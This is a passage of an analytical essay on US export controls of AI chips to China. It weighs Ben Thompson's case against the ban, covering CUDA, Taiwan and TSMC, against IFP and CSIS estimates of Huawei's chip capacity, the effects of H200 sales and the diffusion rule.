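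The estimate is far below SMIC's theoretical ceiling. By IFP's performance figures, a year's output at 300,000 Ascends a month would have more than a third of the computing power of all the Blackwells in use at the end of 2025. IFP's argument therefore depends on SMIC falling well short of that ceiling because of low yields, orders from other customers or a lack of memory. It also depends on the US and its allies maintaining and strengthening the equipment ban.

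IFP then compared the total computing power of the chips that each country would gain from 2026 production. The result depends on number formats. Nvidia's best Blackwell chip does three times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but Hopper and Ascend chips cannot calculate in 4 bits. IFP treats about 70% of American production as able to use the faster format, which multiplies the American total by about 2.4:

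(30% × 1) + (70% × 3) = 2.4

| US lead in compute from 2026 production | 8-bit | 4-bit where possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The lower row covers a range because Chinese demand is uncertain. IFP's summary puts the bottom of that range at 1.2, not 1.3, which makes no practical difference. Its detailed discussion also says both ranges in the lower row use 4-bit calculation. That must be a mistake, because the faster 4-bit format mainly helps the US and so belongs with the higher range.

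The upper row also assumes no smuggling, while the lower one assumes that China smuggles in some Blackwells, so IFP overstates how much H200 sales alone would reduce the lead. Unlimited sales would still matter. IFP estimates that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money.

Thompson could reply that IFP measures the wrong thing, because CUDA's position depends on who uses Huawei's chips as well as how many Huawei sells. IFP grants that a complete ban might lead Beijing to send Ascends to DeepSeek, whose engineers could improve Huawei's software more than a government office could. But it notes that Beijing had already pushed DeepSeek to use Ascends even though the company had Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. Better software would also be of little use while Huawei could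 make so few chips. This answer is convincing for 2026, but less so once SMIC has solved its supply problem.

### The H20 and H200 as a test

Washington has since tried a limited version of what Thompson recommends. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, where the company had reportedly shipped a million of them in 2024. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance.

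The H200 is a better test because it is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything Huawei makes. IFP noted in December 2025 that Beijing had not restricted the H200, and expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers. In January 2026 the US began to consider export applications case by case, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. According to James, each could buy up to about 100,000. But Beijing urged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and then let in only a small part of what Washington had allowed.

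AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips, so that quarter's sales cannot account for the whole stockpile.

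Chinese companies still wanted the chips. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that its most severe problem was a shortage of graphics cards and computing power. In late October 2026, a quoted price for an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was about three times the price a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). One quote is weak evidence of the market price, but it fits the other signs of unmet demand.

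The episode supports Thompson's view that Chinese companies would rather buy from Nvidia. Beijing's restrictions suggest that it shares his belief that American sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers. But they also show why his remedy may not work, since Beijing can limit imports to stop Huawei's customers from buying American chips, whatever Washington allows. Chinese chipmakers showed no sign of slowing down in 2026, and they had little reason to, because so few H200s reached the mainland.

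Thompson's full proposal, to sell China Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei use TSMC, has not been tried. Beijing might accept such a deal even though it refused most H200s. But it would have to trust the US not to cut off the supply again, and the past eight years have given it little reason to.

### How soon powerful AI arrives

The controls could be worthwhile even if they speed up China's chip industry, as long as the US gains enough before China catches up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in a January 2025 essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". According to ICLE, Amodei suggested that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and give whichever country had it a large military advantage. According to Allen's CSIS report, Amodei thought the decisive question was whether China could also get "millions of chips". A country needs that many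 to use powerful AI throughout its economy and armed forces, even if it can train or copy a good model with far fewer.

ICLE contrasts this with a future in which such AI takes ten years or more. China would probably have its own advanced chips by then, so the US would have given up sales and strengthened a competitor for little lasting benefit. ICLE associates Thompson with this second view.

That does not quite fit what Thompson wrote. In "DeepSeek FAQ", on Stratechery, he asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, was close. He answered, "It definitely seems like it." He objected to the ban in that essay because he thought the US should compete by inventing new things rather than by denying China old ones. But if AGI is close, the long-term growth of Chinese chipmakers matters less, and Thompson needs another reason to oppose the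 ban, such as the danger to Taiwan that he raises in his later article.

The forecasts for Chinese hardware support the case for the controls if Amodei's dates are roughly right. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest, and Nvidia will have moved much further ahead by then. The outlook over ten years is less clear. ASML's chief executive has estimated that the EUV ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind, but the reported Shenzhen machine suggests that China could catch up sooner.

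The early arrival of AGI would not settle the matter either. In March 2025, Allen thought that even extremely aggressive controls could give the US a lead of at most a year or two in the race to AGI and beyond. He wants the US to reach AGI first and use it to build more durable advantages. If the US could not build them within a year or two, China would catch up with a stronger chip industry of its own.

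## What the controls cost the United States: lost sales, licensing of other countries, and Taiwan

Even if the controls give the US a lead of a year or two in AI, they could do it more harm than good. The most visible cost is Nvidia's lost sales in China, but Thompson worries more that Chinese developers will stop relying on CUDA. In a February 2025 Stratechery article, he argued that the US is better off with Nvidia in control than with Huawei.

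### CUDA and Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's CUDA software makes it easier to write programs that run on many processing units at once, and it lets old programs run on new chips. According to Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS, a company that leaves Nvidia has to solve many hard software problems that CUDA already solves. Google did this when it moved its AI work to its own chips, and it needed two to three years and heavy investment to see much benefit. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was far behind CUDA in early 2025. DeepSeek tested CANN and thought that it and Huawei's Ascend chips were years away from being a viable alternative.

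Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to write software for Huawei's instead. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Huang said that a platform with more users attracts more developers, whose programs attract more users. He said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that if Nvidia did not compete for them, Chinese platforms would grow at home and then spread around the world. Thompson called this "the real threat to CUDA in the long run", and Huang agreed.

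Huang also said that the April 2025 ban on the H20 had made Nvidia write off about $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion of sales, on which it would have paid perhaps $3 billion in tax. He estimated the whole Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which is about three times the $17 billion that Nvidia earned from Chinese customers in the fiscal year ending in January 2025.

Nvidia has since grown without China. The blog thesythesis.ai reports in *The Bilateral Blockade* that the company took in a record $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026 with no revenue from data-center processors in China. At that rate Nvidia would take in about $326 billion a year, so all of Huang's $50 billion market would add only about 15%. Its licensed Hopper sales to China by late October were small by comparison.

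The two men returned to CUDA in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Thompson asked whether China, with plenty of power and 7-nanometer chips, could build an ecosystem to rival it. Huang said that Chinese laboratories publish their models openly, so the models will reach American industry, Southeast Asia and Europe. He argued that American chips will be ready to run those models if developers everywhere build on American technology, but that buyers abroad will have a reason to choose Huawei if developers build on its technology instead.

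Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends, and Thompson told him in a 2025 interview, "For the record, I agree with you." Their concern is still reasonable, and Allen shares part of it. He thinks DeepSeek's engineers could make CANN a much more serious competitor. But Huang also said in March 2026 that he was not surprised Beijing was keeping Nvidia out, because China wants its own technology to develop. If he is right, ending the chip ban would win back fewer Chinese developers than Thompson hopes.

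### Did American buyers get the chips instead?

Allen argues that selling more chips to China would have meant selling fewer elsewhere. Nvidia had about 90% of the world market, and from 2022 it had more orders than TSMC could fill. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang to take their money. Allen concludes that the chips kept from China went overwhelmingly to American buyers, so lifting the controls would have helped China and hurt the US.

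This is a good answer on revenue. It does not answer Thompson on CUDA, because the American buyers were already using it.

The government has since made Allen's point part of its licensing rules. The January 2026 rule on the H200 requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not reduce the supply for American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) tested whether such sales would reduce that supply, and reached different answers for chips in stock and chips not yet made.

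Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Sales of its Hopper chips outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. IFP therefore found only weak evidence that exporting the existing stock would deprive Americans of chips, though some Americans might have bought them at the price offered to China.

New H200s are different because they need the same scarce factory capacity as newer chips. Demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer production was three times what it could supply, and the three big memory makers had sold all their output for 2026. IFP estimates that the memory in 100,000 H200s would otherwise go into about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a Blackwell chip. Its figures imply that a B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200, so for each H200 exported, the US loses more computing power than China gains:

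0.75 B200s × 2.3 ≈ 1.7 H200s' worth of computing power

Nvidia's behavior supports this. In early March 2026, while waiting for Beijing's approval, it reportedly stopped making H200s and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. By then it had made about 250,000 new H200s. Some of those may be among the H200s held up in Hong Kong, where they are of no use to the United States or China.

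Thompson himself has supplied evidence for Allen's argument. In January 2026 he wrote in Stratechery that TSMC had barely raised its investment after ChatGPT appeared, and was now holding back the whole AI industry. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but a new factory takes two or three years to build, so most of the benefit would come in 2028 and 2029. This is a problem for his proposal to let Huawei back into TSMC, since Huawei would compete with American designers for the same production lines.

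By November, the supply of compute had grown and the industry was short of memory instead, according to Thompson's "AI on the Ballot", which appears with Thompson and Sharp's *The End of Jensen* (2026). Thompson thought public opposition to data centers might be the most stubborn limit. Texas, which has more than a quarter of the American capacity planned by 2030, had stopped issuing new permits in September. If American companies have nowhere to put more chips, they lose less when chips are sold to China. Allen's argument still holds in late 2026 for new chips that use scarce memory, but it could weaken quickly.

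### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have had the US government decide how much AI compute most countries could import. It sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 close allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, were in the first tier and could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third and could buy almost nothing. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states, were in the second.

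The rule capped most second-tier countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the exceptions. Orders up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s needed no license and did not count toward the cap. Buyers who wanted far more had to either be approved as a "national validated end user", which meant accepting security requirements and oversight, or work with a company from a first-tier country that held "universal" approval. American companies with universal approval had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the US and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models, but exempted models that anyone could download.

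Supporters of the rule wanted it to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the most powerful AI systems in the US and allied states. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, endorsed these aims and judged that the rule could help preserve American leadership "despite its risks". Allen saw a possible early benefit in Singapore, which accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2% by shipping address. Singapore had arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle chips to China, and Allen thought it might have become firmer because it was concerned about being in the rule's second tier.

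Huang told Thompson that the rule was "exactly wrong for America". Other critics thought it would give more countries the motive to do without American chips that Thompson says the chip ban gives China. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that the rule would reduce demand for American chips and encourage countries to build computing systems without them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* said the exemption for open models would draw second-tier countries toward open-source AI, to which China contributes the most.

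Thompson had discussed the rule in a subscribers' update on January 14, 2025. According to the public summary, "the motivation makes sense, but the precedent and second-order effects are worrisome." Two weeks later, in "DeepSeek FAQ", he warned more generally against requiring permission for chip sales, and compared such a requirement to the way the European Union regulates technology.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) took a middle position. It described the rule as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with particular countries, and offered advice on what should replace it. The administration had signaled that it wanted something simpler, and in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. That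 week Huang was in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for the announcement of large AI projects, which Thompson called "a big shift".

Since the rule never took full effect, nobody knows whether it would have driven other countries to Chinese suppliers. It was unlikely to do so immediately, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. The danger was that countries would start planning for a time when Huawei could supply them. The November 2026 rule revives part of the idea but for only five more countries, so it burdens America's friends less and better fits the problem of smuggling.

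### Why Thompson thinks the chip ban endangers Taiwan

Thompson's most serious objection concerns war over Taiwan. Taiwan governs itself, with its own military and currency, but has never declared independence, and China claims it. In his February 2025 article, he listed what had kept this arrangement stable, including Taiwan's military strength, its deep economic ties with China and the credibility of American power. He thought the military balance now clearly favored China. The war in Ukraine had depleted American supplies and brought China closer to Russia, which could send China oil and food overland.

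That made TSMC more important as a deterrent. China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips. Cutting China off weakens that reason, as Thompson had warned in 2020, even if China's own chipmakers have made no progress.

Meanwhile, the US has come to depend more on TSMC. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have their AI chips made there. Thompson thinks older kinds of chip might be even harder to replace. Intel is only a few years behind TSMC in advanced chips, but it abandoned its older factories long ago.

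Thompson also thinks the ban affects when China would act against Taiwan. China has had a reason to wait because it grows stronger relative to the US each year. But waiting would become dangerous if the US were about to develop AI that mattered in war and China could not. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March 2026, he went further, arguing that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons and China can't have it, China's best move is to destroy TSMC so that nobody can, which would take only missiles and not an invasion.

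This part of Thompson's argument depends on the controls working. If China can keep up in AI despite them, as he thought DeepSeek might show, it has much less reason to destroy TSMC. His warning therefore becomes stronger the more the ban holds China back, but that would also weaken his complaint that the ban is futile.

### The rest of Thompson's plan

Thompson grants that letting Huawei use TSMC again would threaten Nvidia. He would also let Nvidia sell its best chips to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, so that they have less reason to choose Huawei. The threat is real, since Huawei was already a strong rival in China before it lost access to TSMC in 2020.

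In the May 2025 interview, Thompson said he preferred the equipment ban partly because chipmaking machines are much easier to track than chips. They are larger and there are fewer of them. SMIC still got American tools by acquiring them from other Chinese companies, so an equipment ban needs good enforcement too.

The rest of the plan would reduce America's own dependence on Taiwan. Private companies won't build American factories for older chips, because TSMC has already paid off its old factories and can sell their chips cheaply. Thompson therefore wants the government to subsidize the American factories. Equipping them would also replace some of the sales American toolmakers lost in China.

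Thompson relies on Intel for advanced chips, though its factories have few outside customers. He would have Broadcom or Qualcomm take over Intel's processor business at a nominal price in return for guaranteed orders to its factories. The government would then offer to subsidize Nvidia chips made by Intel. If Nvidia refused, the government would order large numbers of Intel's own AI chips and let companies use them for free, provided they published the results as open source. It would also subsidize chip startups that used Intel, and protect developers from copyright claims over models trained on American-made chips if they released their training data.

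This would take years, and Thompson wants China's dependence on Taiwan to keep the peace in the meantime. But American dependence may also protect Taiwan. Thompson accepts that Taiwan sees TSMC as a way to make sure the US defends it. If the US could make its own chips, it might have less reason to defend Taiwan, which would then have to rely more on China's need for TSMC.

American dependence on Taiwan has not fallen much. Thompson noted in January 2026 that TSMC's Arizona factory made only some of its advanced chips and had to send them to Taiwan for packaging and testing. In November, Thompson and Sharp reported that Intel was still struggling to become a foundry. Thompson now thinks chip designers are more likely to support a rival to TSMC because of shortages than because of the risk of war.

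### Would China accept the bargain?

Thompson offers no direct evidence of how much TSMC affects Beijing's decisions. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed and did not invade, so other things must have held it back, and they may still matter more than TSMC. The chip ban also leaves much of China's dependence on TSMC in place, because the limits on foundries mainly affect AI chips. Most Chinese companies can still have TSMC make chips for phones and other products, though Huawei cannot.

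It is also unclear whether Beijing would let China become more dependent again. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried about China's lack of advanced chips. Thompson doubted that Huawei would turn down TSMC. Huawei's use of shell companies to get dies from TSMC suggests that he was right about the company.

The Chinese government may choose differently, as it did with the H200. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter. Beijing might be more willing to accept chips that Huawei designs and TSMC makes, since these would strengthen a Chinese company. But it could also stockpile them, as Chinese companies did before earlier controls, and keep paying for SMIC's expansion. China would then need TSMC less than its orders suggested.

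Defenders of the controls can also reply that better AI would make China more dangerous in a war over Taiwan. Thompson partly concedes this in "Anthropic and Alignment", where he admitted that his proposals would probably help America's adversaries develop autonomous weapons much sooner. His plan would give China more to lose from a war but also a better chance of winning it. Whether that makes Taiwan safer depends on how much Beijing values TSMC, and his evidence is weakest on that point.

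Dario Amodei, the best-known supporter of the controls among AI executives, has compared selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of a March interview, Thompson complained that Amodei's only public response to the danger of a conflict over Taiwan was that it would slow the adoption of AI.

According to the same summary, Thompson says China should be able to buy chips "a generation or two behind" the best. In February 2025 he wanted to sell it the best chips. According to Stratechery's *Trade*, he also saw the decision to allow H200 sales as a return to longstanding American policy. If he has narrowed his proposal, the US would give up less of its lead, but the proposal would also do less to ease China's fear of falling behind, which he thinks could lead it to attack.

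Thompson's November 2026 article makes his original proposal harder to defend. He wrote that China's power supply "may be an insurmountable advantage" once it masters leading-edge chips. Selling China Nvidia's best chips would let it use that advantage immediately, just as American voters are blocking new data centers. Thompson has always accepted faster Chinese progress in AI in exchange for protecting Taiwan, but by his own account China would now gain more from the chips than when he first made the proposal.
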